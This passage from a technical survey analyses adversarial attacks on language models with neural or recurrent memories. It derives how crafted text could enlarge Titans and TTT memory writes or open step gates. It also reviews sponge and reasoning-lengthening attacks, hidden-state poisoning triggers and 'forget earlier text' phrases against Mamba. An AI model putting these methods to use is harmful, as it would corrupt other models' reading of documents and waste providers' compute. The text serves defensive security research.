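The gradient of a linear memory then contains no M, and the write size is θ||v|| · ||k|| whatever the memory holds. In the toy memory, the value (0.9, 0) causes a write of 0.09 and the value (−1, 0) a write of 0.1, so an attacker gains almost nothing by contradicting the stored content. Repetition no longer reduces the write either. The attacker would instead look for tokens with long value vectors and high step gates.

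Hu points out that this independence applies to a linear memory, or to the last layer of a deeper one while the earlier layers stay fixed. In a deeper memory, the gradient for the earlier layers still passes through the current weights.

The language model that Liu and colleagues retrained with reversed updates used a dot product. Hu's analysis explains how the memory could still store information even though the model performed well. A model that updates to increase its loss produces the same outputs as one that updates to decrease it, if the second starts from negated final-layer weights and negates what it reads from the memory. Training can find either version, so similar results after retraining don't settle whether the layer works as a memory.

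Reversing the updates of an already trained model has a very different effect. When Hu did this to a TTT-Linear model of 760 million parameters, which uses the squared error, its perplexity rose from 12.77 to about 2,596. Freezing the memory raised it only to 54.18. Writes in the wrong direction therefore did far more harm than no writes, but Hu reversed every write in every layer, which an attacker who supplies only part of the text could not do. The experiment shows that the output of these models depends heavily on what the inner loop writes, which Di Nepi and colleagues' small reimplementation of Titans had left in doubt.

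### Why the attacker needs a second derivative

An ordinary adversarial example is an input with small changes that cause a fixed model to make a mistake. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast way to make one for an image classifier:

change to the image = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the classifier's loss, and its gradient is taken with respect to the image x. Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, one network misclassified 89.4% of altered images of handwritten digits. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to the networks' nearly linear behavior, which lets hundreds of tiny changes, each aligned with the weights, add up to a large change in the output.

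The input to a neural memory also determines the loss that the memory is about to reduce. Sofer, Shaked and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers*, studied the same situation in optimizers that solve signal-processing problems in repeated small steps. Altering the input reshapes the loss surface, so the optimizer moves toward a different minimum. For a fixed number of steps, their bound on how far the result can move depends on the step size. A neural memory is closely analogous, since each token's key and value define a loss surface on which the layer takes one step. However, Sofer and colleagues made small changes to continuous signals and measured the effect on the optimizer's answer, not on a memory that goes on to process more input.

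To enlarge the step itself, the attacker has to know how the gradient with respect to the memory responds to the input. The quantity to maximize is already a first derivative, and differentiating it again gives

∇ₓ||∇_M ℓ||² = 2(∂²ℓ/∂M∂x)ᵀ ∇_M ℓ

The middle factor is a mixed second derivative, which describes how each weight's gradient changes with each component of the input. In the one-number memory with loss (m − 2)²x², the gradient with respect to m is 2(m − 2)x², and its derivative with respect to x is 4(m − 2)x. At m = 0 and x = 1, these are −4 and −8. Raising x to 1.1 changes the gradient from −4 to −4.84, so the write grows by about a fifth.

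For a linear memory with keys of length 1, the attacker doesn't need to differentiate through the inner gradient, because raising the loss also makes the gradient larger. For other memories this calculation is feasible, since the outer loop already does it during training. *GradMem* likewise uses second-order training through several inner steps. A white-box attacker could reuse the same software, holding the model's parameters fixed and varying the input.

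*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) describes an attack on image classifiers that adapt to each batch of test images, which leads to a similar nested problem. Differentiating through the adaptation took a lot of computation, so most of the experiments treated the weights as unchanged by the gradient update. The attack still worked because these classifiers also recompute normalization statistics from the batch, and the malicious images could affect predictions through those statistics. An attacker who wants to enlarge the update has to include it in the calculation.

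### Earlier work on inputs with chosen gradients

Researchers have optimized inputs for the size of the gradients they cause, in one case to make the gradients as small as possible. In a *proof-of-learning* scheme, a developer proves that they trained a model by handing over intermediate versions of its weights and the data used between them. A verifier repeats some of the training steps and checks that the weights match. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged such proofs. They invented a series of intermediate weights that lay close together, then altered images until training on them hardly moved the model. The squared norm of the gradient fell from 61.13 to 0.12, and the loss from 0.43 to 0.04, within 10 or 20 steps (the paper gives both numbers). Each step took three gradient computations, while an ordinary training step takes one.

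The attack shows that optimizing an input through a parameter gradient is practical for image classifiers of moderate size. However, shrinking the gradient is easier than raising it. An image that the model classifies correctly and confidently has a small loss and a small gradient, so Zhang and colleagues could achieve most of the reduction by lowering the loss. Raising the gradient has no such natural end point, and in a deep memory it can require something other than raising the loss.

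Zhang and colleagues first had the more ambitious aim of finding images that would move the weights to a particular target in one step. The error was much larger than a genuine proof's (0.28 compared with 0.03 on one measure). They explain that training is suited to reducing a loss, not to steering it to a chosen value. For the same reason, writing a specific false fact into a neural memory may be harder than causing a large write, although some of the difficulty they had came from how far away their target was.

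To audit a model, privacy researchers plant artificial examples called canaries in its training data, then test whether the model reveals that it has seen them. A canary should leave a clear trace in the weights, which favours examples with large or unusual gradients. *Beyond Membership* (2025) distinguishes canaries that an auditor inserts directly as gradients from those that the auditor has to create as inputs. The paper describes the second kind as more realistic, because an adversary is unlikely to have direct access to a model's gradients. Its method for creating input canaries starts from a real sample, such as an image, and adjusts it using a loss that compares the parameter gradients of the original and altered versions. An attacker on a neural memory faces the same constraint, since planted text can influence the gradient only through the model's own processing.

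Differentially private training, which protects individual examples, shrinks any gradient above a set norm and then adds noise. Auditors therefore gain nothing by pushing a canary's gradient past that norm, and beyond it only the gradient's direction can make the canary stand out.

Most recent audits of language models don't optimize text. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had a language model write emails at a high temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely. They added 3,000 of these emails to a collection of company emails and fine-tuned Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on the result. After fine-tuning, the improbable emails were easier to detect than real emails, fill-in templates or pairs of rare tokens. Strings of random tokens look much like the most improbable emails, but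 they were harder to detect unless each string appeared 30 times. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the emails keep some structure because the model chose each token based on the ones before it.

More disorder therefore did not always leave a stronger trace. The result comes from repeated training of small adapter matrices, which differs from a single step in a neural memory, and it measures what the model retained rather than the size of its gradients. Still, it is a reason not to assume that gibberish is the best material for an attack.

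*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) made canaries for GPT-2, an early language model, by adding new tokens to its vocabulary. It describes this step as essential for meaningful success against privately trained models. Auditors can add tokens because they run the training, but someone who writes a web page can only use the tokens that already exist.

### Between the text and the memory

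An attacker could pick any key and value in the toy memory, but in a real model, several stages of computation determine which keys, values and step gates a text can produce.

The most basic difficulty is that tokens are discrete. A derivative gives a direction in which to move a token's vector, but a small step in that direction almost never lands on another token. Image attacks can make small changes to hundreds of pixels, whereas replacing a token changes its whole vector at once. *Detectability without Interference* (2026), which designs canaries for privacy audits, avoids a discrete search by holding the class labels fixed and optimizing only the continuous inputs. An attacker on text has no continuous inputs to optimize. The Titans models use a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁹⁰ passages of 20 tokens. The attacker can use derivatives to choose promising replacements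 but then has to run the model to see how large a write each one causes.

On the other hand, an attacker has more freedom with planted text than with an altered photograph, because no one may ever read a passage deep in a long document, whereas changes to an image must be small enough to escape notice.

The key and the value also come from the same vector, through matrices that the attacker cannot change. If both matrices in the toy memory were the identity and the layer rescaled only the key to length 1, every value would point in the same direction as its key. No token could then pair the key (1, 0) with the value (−1, 0), and with M = I, a token vector would cause a write only if its length differed from 1. Real projection matrices are less restrictive, but a given model may still have no token that, in any context, produces the combination of key and value an attacker would like best.

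Behrouz and colleagues pass queries, keys and values through SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small numbers no lower than about −0.28. If this is the last operation on the value, no entry can be strongly negative. The most damaging value along the first axis of the toy memory would then be (−0.28, 0), with a write of 0.26 instead of 0.4, unless the attacker could use large positive values. They also apply a short convolution after each projection, which mixes in neighbouring tokens. Since keys and values have separate convolutions, neighbouring words can affect the two differently, so the attacker regains some of the freedom lost because keys and values share a token vector.

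Whether an attacker can make values very long depends on details that the Titans paper leaves out for simplicity, including where the model normalizes its vectors. Many language models rescale each token's vector before projecting it. If a Titans implementation did so, the projection matrix would limit the length of every value, which would also limit the error.

In the variant that uses memory as a context, attention mixes what the memory returned into the vector before the layer writes it, so the old memory content affects the write through both the error and that vector. In the other two variants, the memory in each block receives the block's input before that block applies attention, though in every block except the lowest, the input has already passed through attention in earlier blocks. Behrouz and colleagues didn't test whether attention would filter out planted text. A passage that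 attracts a lot of attention might instead get more of its content into the write.

The step gate may be the hardest part to predict. The outer loop trained it on ordinary text to improve predictions, and writing noise into the memory would normally make later predictions worse. The gate may therefore have learned to close when the text looks like noise. An attacker who made the text stranger would then increase the error but shrink the gate. Cui's comparison of caches gives some indirect support. With keys of length 1, only the step gate can make the tokens with the largest errors differ from those with the largest writes. Since the two caches performed so differently, many tokens with large errors must have had small gates. No one appears to have measured how the gate of a Titans or TTT model responds to noise or to hostile text.

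An attack can also target the gate, and might gain more by opening it than by raising the surprise. In a TTT layer, the input to the gate's sigmoid is θ_lr · x, a linear function of the token's vector, and Goodfellow and colleagues found such functions easy to manipulate. If ordinary text gives θ_lr · x = −4, the sigmoid is 0.018. Text that raised θ_lr · x to 0 would increase the sigmoid to 0.5, making the write 28 times as large for the same gradient. With squared error and keys of length 1, getting that increase from the error alone would require a loss almost 800 times as large.

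In Hu's measurements on *War and Peace*, the step size multiplied by the squared length of the key was typically between 0.001 and 0.04, depending on the layer and the model. Under the plain delta rule, this product is the fraction of the error that one write removes, so an ordinary token would correct between 0.1% and 4% of the error on its key. The released layers also normalize the output, so the fraction is only a rough guide. With a step of 0.1 and no factor of ½ in the loss, the toy memory removes a fifth of the error per write, so it learns considerably faster than these models do on ordinary prose.

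Finally, an attacker must decide whether to maximize the total write across a model's many memories or concentrate on a few layers. The networks that Hu examined have 24 layers, each with its own projections and step gates. A large write in a low layer also changes what the higher layers receive and could make their writes smaller.

### What an attacker can estimate

A white-box attacker can run the model on a passage and read every key, value, error and step gate, as Hu did for ordinary prose. The attacker can then compare passages by the actual change in the weights and use derivatives to guide the search. The main unknown is the text before the planted passage, which determines what the memory holds when the passage arrives and, through attention, also affects the vectors the passage produces. If the passage is at the very start of a sequence, the memory still has its trained starting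 weights, which the attacker knows exactly. For a passage in the middle of somebody else's document, the attacker would have to look for text that causes large writes on average over many plausible beginnings. A dot-product memory removes part of this uncertainty, because the write doesn't depend on the stored content once the key, value and step gate are known.

A black-box attacker sees none of these quantities. Comparing the model's later answers after a planted passage and after a harmless one would show that the passage had some effect, but not that the memory caused it. In a model that also has attention, the passage can affect an answer directly while it is still within the attention window. Even if the effect on the memory were clear, the attacker couldn't tell whether it came from a large gradient or an open gate. Response time doesn't help under a soft gate, because the layer does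 the same amount of computation whatever the size of the write. Token probabilities, where a service provides them, reveal surprisal but not write size.

The attacker could instead optimize a passage on a public model and hope that it works on the hidden one. Ordinary adversarial examples often transfer this way. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial images against one network, and a second network they had trained to resist such attacks misclassified 19.6% of them. The original network misclassified 40.9% of the images made against the resistant one, compared with 89.4% of those made against itself. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), canaries tuned on a small image classifier also outperformed standard ones in audits of larger classifiers from a related family.

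Passages may transfer less well between models with neural memories. Two separately trained models can represent the same sentence with quite different keys and values, and their step gates may open for different kinds of text. But a passage only needs to produce a large write in both models, not the same one, and that could still happen if similar text is hard for both to fit. Researchers could test this directly with the released TTT models of 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters by optimizing passages on one and measuring the writes they cause in the other.

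## Sponge examples and attacks on gates that control computation

Optimizing text to force large memory writes would be new, but attackers have maximized other internal quantities before. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced inputs that make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. As with a forced write, the attacker targets what the model does while processing the input, and the model's answer may not matter. Later attacks of this family raise gate values past a threshold, so they are the most similar attacks tested so far to one on a memory that stores information selectively.

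### Two sources of extra work

Two inputs of the same size can cost a model very different amounts of energy, for two reasons.

One is length, because unfamiliar strings need more tokens per character. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, a 16-character word takes 4 tokens when spelled correctly and 7 with a single typo, while a string of the same length with slashes between its letters takes 16. A translation model then produces its output one token at a time, and each step depends on all the input tokens and the output so far. A short input can therefore lead to both a long token sequence and a long output.

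The other reason is activation density, the share of a network's internal values that are not zero. Many networks set all negative values to zero, and some specialized chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that produces fewer zeros reduces that saving.

To find sponge text, Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. It starts with a pool of random strings, scores each by its energy cost, keeps the best 10%, joins the beginning of one to the end of another, and changes some words at random. A white-box attacker can estimate the cost from the network's internals, while a black-box attacker measures energy or response time. For images, they also used a gradient-based optimizer to minimize

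−Σₗ ||aₗ||

where aₗ is the vector of activations in layer l. They didn't use this method on text because tokens are discrete.

The extra energy that sponge examples used varied widely by task, as did their advantage over random strings. On one English-to-German translator, 15-character sponge examples used 31 times as much energy on a graphics processor as natural text of the same length, while random strings used only 1.4 times as much. On a pronoun-resolution task with 50-character inputs, sponge examples used 26.6 times as much energy as natural text, and random strings used 13.5 times as much. On a test of grammatical judgement with 15-character inputs, sponge examples used only 11% more energy than natural text.

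Sponge examples were also much less effective on models other than the one they were made for. Text optimized against one translator raised the energy or time that three others needed by a factor of 1.6 to 3.3, compared with 26 to 43 on the original. However, the attack worked on a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure translator, when it had direct feedback from that service. Using only response times, the genetic algorithm found 50-character inputs that took Azure up to 6 seconds to translate instead of 1 millisecond, and some of the translations were thousands of characters long.

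On image classifiers, where input and output sizes are fixed, energy use rose by 1–3%, measured on a simulated chip that skips zeros. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks on speed and energy use, report that a later study could not reproduce the original vision results. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) used plain, uniform images to derive simpler attacks, which worked about as well and took a fraction of the computing time. Length has turned out to be much the stronger of the two sources of extra energy use.

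In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) moved the attack into training, so that the finished model uses more energy on every input. This requires control over some of the training updates, which someone who only writes a web page doesn't have.

### Sponge inputs for spiking networks

Activation density matters more in spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses and are otherwise inactive. On chips built for them, energy use is roughly proportional to the number of pulses. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) attacked three such networks, which recognize handwritten digits, spoken digits and gestures. When they optimized a separate change for each input, the number of operations rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, and the network kept its original prediction for at least 98% of inputs.

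They also built a universal sponge, a single fixed pattern of changes that an attacker can apply to every input. To make it, they averaged the gradient of the attack's objective over 100 to 200 training examples and flipped the positions where a change would help most. This took about a minute, but the effect was much weaker. Operations rose by a factor of only 1.09 to 1.24, and the network kept its prediction for 73–91% of inputs. On gestures, the increase fell from 160% with individual changes to 9% with the universal pattern. (The energy figures are estimates, which Raptis and Stratigopoulos got by multiplying operation counts by a published figure for an Intel chip.)

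Someone who plants a passage in a document has a similar problem, because they don't know what the memory will hold when the model reaches it. The comparison suggests that an attack tuned to one known context could lose much of its effect in others. But it isn't a clean measure of that loss, because the universal pattern came from a single round of gradients and changed fewer positions than the individual attacks did.

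### Long outputs and long reasoning

Attacks on today's language models mostly try to make answers longer. As *ThinkTrap* (2025) explains, a model runs a full pass for every token it generates, so the computation an answer requires grows roughly in proportion to its length. *Chatter Attack* (2026) explicitly aims to find a prefix that maximizes the number of output tokens. The model stops when it generates an end-of-sequence token, so the attacker tries to keep that token improbable at every step. The malicious text can come from the user or from a document or code repository that the model reads.

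Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives an attacker more text to lengthen. *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* (2026) assigns the model personas that lengthen both its hidden reasoning and its visible output. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to attack reasoning models whose internals the attacker cannot see.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a language model to write short, natural-looking prompts that make other models reason at length. Prompts of at most 256 tokens led to an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens, and the attack produced six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary queries. The targets included Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. In a simulated service that cut every response off at 32,000 tokens, malicious requests made up 10% of the traffic but took 64.3% of the computing time, and roughly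 halved the throughput for everyone else. Shumailov and colleagues had proposed such a cut-off as a defence. It limits the computation each request can use, but a generous limit still allows a lot of damage.

Prompts that make the target model reason for longer also take longer to test, because the model has to finish reasoning first. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the length of the reasoning from the target's internal state. Each prediction takes about 0.2 milliseconds. The predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the actual lengths on the model used for training, and 0.56 on others. A white-box attacker on a neural memory would not need such a shortcut, because scoring a candidate passage takes one pass over a fixed number of tokens, whether its writes are large or small.

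### Raising a gate past its threshold

Some networks save computation by skipping parts of themselves on easy inputs. A small gating network looks at the input and gives each optional part i a value Gᵢ(x) between 0 and 1. The model runs that part if the value reaches a threshold τ and skips it otherwise:

gᵢ = 1 if Gᵢ(x) ≥ τ, gᵢ = 0 if Gᵢ(x) < τ

An attacker who can open all the gates makes the network as slow as one that never skips anything. The first such attack, ILFO, appeared in 2020. Pan, Foo and colleagues (2023), in *GradMDM*, start from essentially the same loss, which the attacker minimizes by changing an image:

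L = γ · (mean squared change to the image) − Σᵢ min(Gᵢ, τ)

The first term keeps the change hard to see, and γ sets its importance. The second term rewards higher gate values only up to the threshold, because raising the value further has no effect once the gate is open.

This loss can waste effort on gates that never open. Suppose two gates have values of 0.4 and 0.2, the threshold is 0.5, and the attacker can raise the sum of the values by only 0.12 before the change to the image becomes too visible. The loss rewards both gates equally, so they end up at 0.46 and 0.26, and both stay shut. GradMDM raises each term to a power α:

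−Σᵢ min(Gᵢ, τ)^α

With α = 4, the value Pan and colleagues used, the first gate initially has eight times the gradient of the second. The first gate reaches 0.5 after the sum has risen by about 0.11, so one gate opens within the same budget.

Opening one gate can also close another. SkipNet, one of the networks GradMDM attacks, has 32 gates that all depend on the same image. GradMDM computes one gradient that would open the closed gates and another that would further raise the values of the open ones. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the first that would lower those values.

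Pan and colleagues measured the share of the saved computation that each attack restored. For SkipNet on the ImageNet photographs, GradMDM restored 99.3% and ILFO 81.4%, and GradMDM changed the images less. A version of SkipNet trained with reinforcement learning to skip more was harder to attack. GradMDM restored 73.4% on ImageNet and 30.0% on a set of smaller images, while ILFO restored 49.6% and 5.2%. For this version on ImageNet, most of GradMDM's improvement came from raising the terms to a power, which restored 69.0% by itself. Removing conflicts between gradients restored 54.0% by itself. An attack took just over a second per image.

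The altered images also reduced SkipNet's accuracy from 77.5% to 36.2%. When Pan and colleagues added a term to preserve the correct label, accuracy returned to 77.5% and the attack still restored 99.3% of the computation SkipNet had saved.

Images made for SkipNet restored 42.5% of the computation saved by its harder version, but 93.7% of that saved by ManiDP, a network of a different design that skips channels within a layer. Other attacks transfer worse. Gu and colleagues discuss an independent test of four attacks that overload object detectors, in which no attack worked across versions or sizes of the same detector. It is hard to guess from these results how well a passage made for one neural memory would work on another.

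GradMDM attacked only image networks, where an attacker can make small continuous changes, but gates that read text are vulnerable too. Gu and colleagues describe attacks that slowed language models with early exits up to fivefold, and others that raised the operation count two- to threefold in models that skim over unimportant tokens. One study found triggers that slowed such models on many different inputs. Training the models on attack examples, known as adversarial training, did not prevent these slowdowns. Rewriting the input with another language model first worked better.

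### From computation gates to memory gates

The step gate of a TTT layer has much the same form as the gates that GradMDM attacks, since both apply a sigmoid to a trained function of the input. A white-box attacker can therefore search in the same way for text that raises the step gate's value. The experiments on text gates suggest that discrete tokens do not prevent such attacks, although nobody appears to have tried one on a step gate.

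The best objective would depend on the type of gate, however. GradMDM's loss stops rewarding increases in a gate's value once it reaches the threshold, which would suit a hard gate with a fixed threshold. With a step gate, the attacker would instead maximize the write size, which keeps growing as the gate opens. SR-TTT's threshold follows recent losses, so the attacker would have to target a threshold that rises as the model reads the planted text.

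Gates would probably conflict in memories as well, since a word that opens the step gate in one layer may close it in another. GradMDM removes the conflicting part of a change, which an attacker choosing among discrete tokens cannot do. Such an attacker could instead reject replacements that shrink the writes already achieved in other layers.

Opening a computation gate makes the model do more work but does not necessarily cause it to lose any information, whereas a forced write can damage or displace what the memory already holds.

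Surprising inputs don't slow down the published memories. For every token, Titans and TTT layers compute the key, value, error and gradient and then update the weights, which takes the same number of operations whether the error is 0 or 100. Ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip scattered zeros, as Gu and colleagues note, so zeros make little difference to the running time. A surprising passage therefore uses up room in the memory but takes no extra time, and it harms whoever relies on the model's reading of that document. A conventional sponge attack instead costs the provider money and can slow the service for other users.

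Both kinds of attack can exploit the number of tokens in an input. The model writes to memory once per token, so a 16-character string that splits into 16 tokens causes four times as many writes as a word that splits into four. This could help an attacker with limited space, such as a comment field, if the step gate doesn't close on unusual strings.

The model's own output also passes through the memory, so an attack that prolongs the reasoning causes more writes. Suppose a Titans layer forgets 0.1% of its content per token. After 5,000 tokens of reasoning, less than 1% of the original content remains, except for anything the model has written again, even if none of those tokens is surprising. A prompt that induces long reasoning might therefore erase the earlier part of a document more effectively than text that maximizes the gradient. This depends on the forgetting rate, which the trained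 model could keep close to zero while it reasons.

### Memories that could take extra time

Surprise itself would increase running time only if the memory took more steps or kept more entries for surprising inputs. The designs that come closest to doing this mostly limit the total number of steps or entries.

An attacker can force Sim's gate to run updates it would otherwise have skipped, but the gate then raises its threshold. In the earlier example, it updated on all 20 planted chunks and then skipped the next 29. It therefore updated on 41% of the 49 chunks, below its target of half, and the attack added no computation over that stretch. Mei and colleagues' method has a fixed budget of gradient steps, and SR-TTT and Cui's model have caches of fixed size. In all of these designs, a planted passage takes writes or cache space away from other text, and the total hardly grows.

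A developer could instead let the memory repeat its gradient step until the loss falls below a target. In the one-number memory with a step size of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the error. If the target is a loss of 0.01, a token with an initial error of 0.5 needs 8 steps, and one with an error of 4 needs 17. The second token starts with 64 times the loss but takes only about twice as many steps, so maximizing surprise would be an inefficient way to slow such a memory down.

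Contradictions within a chunk would be more effective. Suppose the chunk pairs the key 1 with the value 2 and later with the value −2. A memory that stores a single number can't fit both, and its lowest possible average loss is 4. It would never reach its target loss and would keep updating until it hit the step limit, like a language model that never produces its end-of-sequence token. A larger memory could fit both pairs if their keys differed enough, so the attacker would need text that produces nearly identical keys with conflicting values.

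No one appears to have built and attacked a neural memory of this kind, but attacks have defeated similar stopping rules in other networks. The GradMDM attack eliminated 99.0% of the computational savings of SACT, an image network that stops processing once a halting score is high enough. Gu and colleagues also describe an attack on neural ODEs, networks that solve a differential equation and take more steps when the solution is harder to approximate. The attack produced inputs that took 335% longer to process than ordinary ones.

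If a cache had no fixed size, extra entries would slow the model down. Suppose a gate normally stores 5% of tokens, but stores every token of a planted 10,000-token passage. The cache then holds 10,000 entries from that passage instead of 500, and the model has to compare every later token with all of them. In the worst case, the model stores everything, as an ordinary Transformer does. Like GradMDM, the attack would cancel the reduction in computation that the gate was meant to provide.

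Object trackers in self-driving systems show how such a list can grow. A tracker keeps an entry for each object it has seen recently and compares new detections with all of them. In one experiment reported by Gu and colleagues, false objects raised the average number of entries from about 20 to 1,678, and tracking time from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds per frame. The attack still worked when the system limited detections per frame, because unmatched entries survive from one frame to the next. A memory that capped new entries per chunk, but not the total, would have the same weakness.

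Variable running time would also help a black-box attacker. In the published designs, an attacker cannot infer write size from response time. If a memory took longer to process surprising text, an attacker could time different passages and keep the slowest, as the genetic algorithm did with the Azure translator. The signal would be noisy and would favour text that is slow to fit rather than text that causes the largest write, but the attacker would no longer need access to the model's weights.

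## Measured overwriting in recurrent language models

No published experiment appears to have used crafted text to enlarge memory writes in Titans, TTT layers or a delta-rule memory such as Gated DeltaNet, or to make these systems lose earlier content. The lack of public code may explain this for Titans, but not for TTT layers.

Existing experiments all differ from this case in some way. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found that a few gradient steps before answering weaken the safety training of ordinary Transformers, but those models have no memory layer and discard the new weights after each answer. Other researchers have attacked the stored records of AI agents. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), one attack succeeded more than 80% of the time after poisoning less than 0.1% of the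 records. *MemPoison* (2026) targets agents that keep only selected parts of a conversation, and this selection works somewhat like a hard gate.

Perry (2020), in *Lethean Attack*, showed early on that chosen inputs can make a model forget through its own test-time updates. The model sorted small photographs into ten categories with 90.2% accuracy. Before classifying each image, it took one gradient step on a side task, identifying the image's rotation, and kept the new weights for the next image. Perry fed it training images that were already rotated, so the side task taught it the wrong orientations. A few dozen of these images sharply reduced accuracy, and about 1,000 brought it down to chance. Images of random pixels had no effect, so unfamiliar input alone was not enough to cause forgetting. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* later cautioned that studies of these attacks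 may overstate the risk if they assume too powerful an attacker.

The closest measured case in language models involves Mamba, a recurrent model whose memory is a fixed-size array of numbers, called the hidden state, instead of a small network. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, tested whether a short planted string, or trigger, can make the model lose what it read before. (Bonetto (2026), in *SpectralGuard*, also attacks Mamba's memory by the same route.)

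### How a few tokens can displace the old state

At each token, Mamba shrinks its hidden state h and adds something new:

hₜ = Āₜhₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜxₜ, Āₜ = exp(ΔₜA)

Here xₜ is the token's vector. The outer loop sets A, whose entries are negative, so every entry of Āₜ lies between 0 and 1 and gives the share of the old state that survives. The step Δₜ depends on the token:

Δₜ = softplus(linear function of xₜ)

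The softplus function turns any number into a positive one. Since B̄ₜ also depends on Δₜ, the same step controls both how much the model forgets and how much it writes. For a state with a single number and A = −1, the update becomes a weighted average of the old state and the token's content u:

hₜ = e^(−Δₜ) hₜ₋₁ + (1 − e^(−Δₜ)) uₜ

Suppose the state is 10 and six tokens arrive, each with u = 1. If Δ is 0.01 for all of them, the old content shrinks to 9.4, and the six tokens together add 0.06. If Δ is 1, each token shrinks the old content to 37% of its previous value, so after six tokens 0.025 of it remains, and the new tokens together add almost 1.

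Le Mercier and colleagues derive a general version of this. If every token in the trigger leaves at most a fraction ρ of the state, then L tokens leave at most ρᴸ of it. Let m be the largest contribution that any of these tokens can make, and let the trigger end with that token. The old content is then smaller than the final token's contribution once

L > log(||h|| / m) / (−log ρ)

In the example with Δ = 1, ρ is 0.37 and m is 0.63, so three tokens are enough. If each token could leave up to 99% of the state, the formula would require 275 tokens for the same m. The formula always gives some length because every token shrinks the state, but a short trigger exists only if Δ can get large enough in a trained model. Old content can also remain when the condition holds. After three tokens in the example, the original 10 has shrunk to 0.50, which is not much less than the last token's 0.63.

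The state of a real Mamba model is harder to clear than that of this toy model, because it has many entries that decay at different rates. Each block (one layer of the model together with its surrounding operations) also combines what it reads from the state with a separate projection of the current token, and Le Mercier and colleagues say the theory alone doesn't determine how much this dilutes the poisoning. But a pure Mamba model has no attention, so it can't recover what the state has lost from the earlier text.

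### The six-token search

To check that short triggers exist, Le Mercier and colleagues built them one token at a time. At each position they tried 1,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 and kept the one that most increased

cos(h(text + trigger), h(trigger))

The measure of overwriting is the cosine similarity between the model's state after it reads an informative text followed by the trigger and its state after it reads the trigger alone. A value of 1 means the two states point in the same direction, so the earlier text no longer affects that direction.

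The triggers were nonsense strings, and the best six-token one reached 0.997 when the search was repeated with 100 random seeds. After the second token, the remaining gap shrank roughly exponentially, as the derivation predicts.

The search tried only 6,000 of about 10²⁸ possible six-token strings and used no derivatives, yet it pushed an internal quantity close to its limit. Having to search over discrete tokens was therefore little obstacle here, so a similar search on a neural memory looks more feasible.

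At a cosine similarity of 0.997, the part of the state that points in a different direction can still be about 8% as long as the rest, and later layers might be able to read information from it. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the state.

Le Mercier and colleagues describe this search as a "hard-label black-box" scenario, meaning the attacker sees only the model's final answers. But calculating the similarity requires the hidden states, which such an attacker can't see. The search shows what a white-box attacker could do, or an attacker who made a trigger on an open model and hoped it would work on another.

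### What the triggers did to the model's answers

The benchmark, RoBench-25, tests whether a model can still answer questions about a text after reading a trigger. The texts are the titles and abstracts of 120 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and average 261 tokens each. The abstracts are too recent for the main models to have seen in training. Each abstract has two true/false questions, one whose answer is true and one whose answer is false. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and a person and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked them.

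In the main tests, the prompt contains one target abstract, then the trigger, then six unrelated abstracts and finally the questions. Some versions add a warning at the start to disregard any request to forget, a reminder at the end to remember the target abstract, or both. The score is

skill = max(0, (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5)

so guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. (The formula printed in the paper has 1 − accuracy in the numerator, which would give a perfect model 0, but the results follow the form above.)

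The researchers wrote the first seven triggers as ordinary phrases, without optimization. Some told the model to ignore earlier text, while others imitated an answer from the model or a system message saying its memory was gone. An attacker can write such phrases without access to the model. The table gives the published scores, except for the Mamba and Pythia averages, which are derived from the reported percentage changes.

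| Model | Design | Tuned to follow instructions | Skill without a trigger | Skill with the seven phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | Recurrent | No | 0.242 | About 0.09 on average |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | No | 0.033 | About 0.05 on average |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | Yes | 1.000 | 0.998 on average |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | Yes | 1.000 | 0.992 to 1.000 |

Mamba's skill fell by an average of 62%, but it started at only 0.242, so its accuracy fell from about 62% to about 55%. Five of the seven phrases lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points across all versions of the prompt. The other two lowered it by less than 2 points.

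Le Mercier and colleagues also tested whether Mamba could do the task at all. Without a trigger, it answered 61.5% of 960 prompts correctly, which they found to be far above chance. The prompts were four versions of each of 240 questions, but 61.5% of 240 would still be clearly better than guessing. So the phrases did make Mamba lose some information, though it retained little to begin with. In a separate round of tests with the closing reminder, its accuracy without a trigger was 59.2%, compared with 63.8% in the main results. That difference is nearly as large as the effect of the weaker successful phrases.

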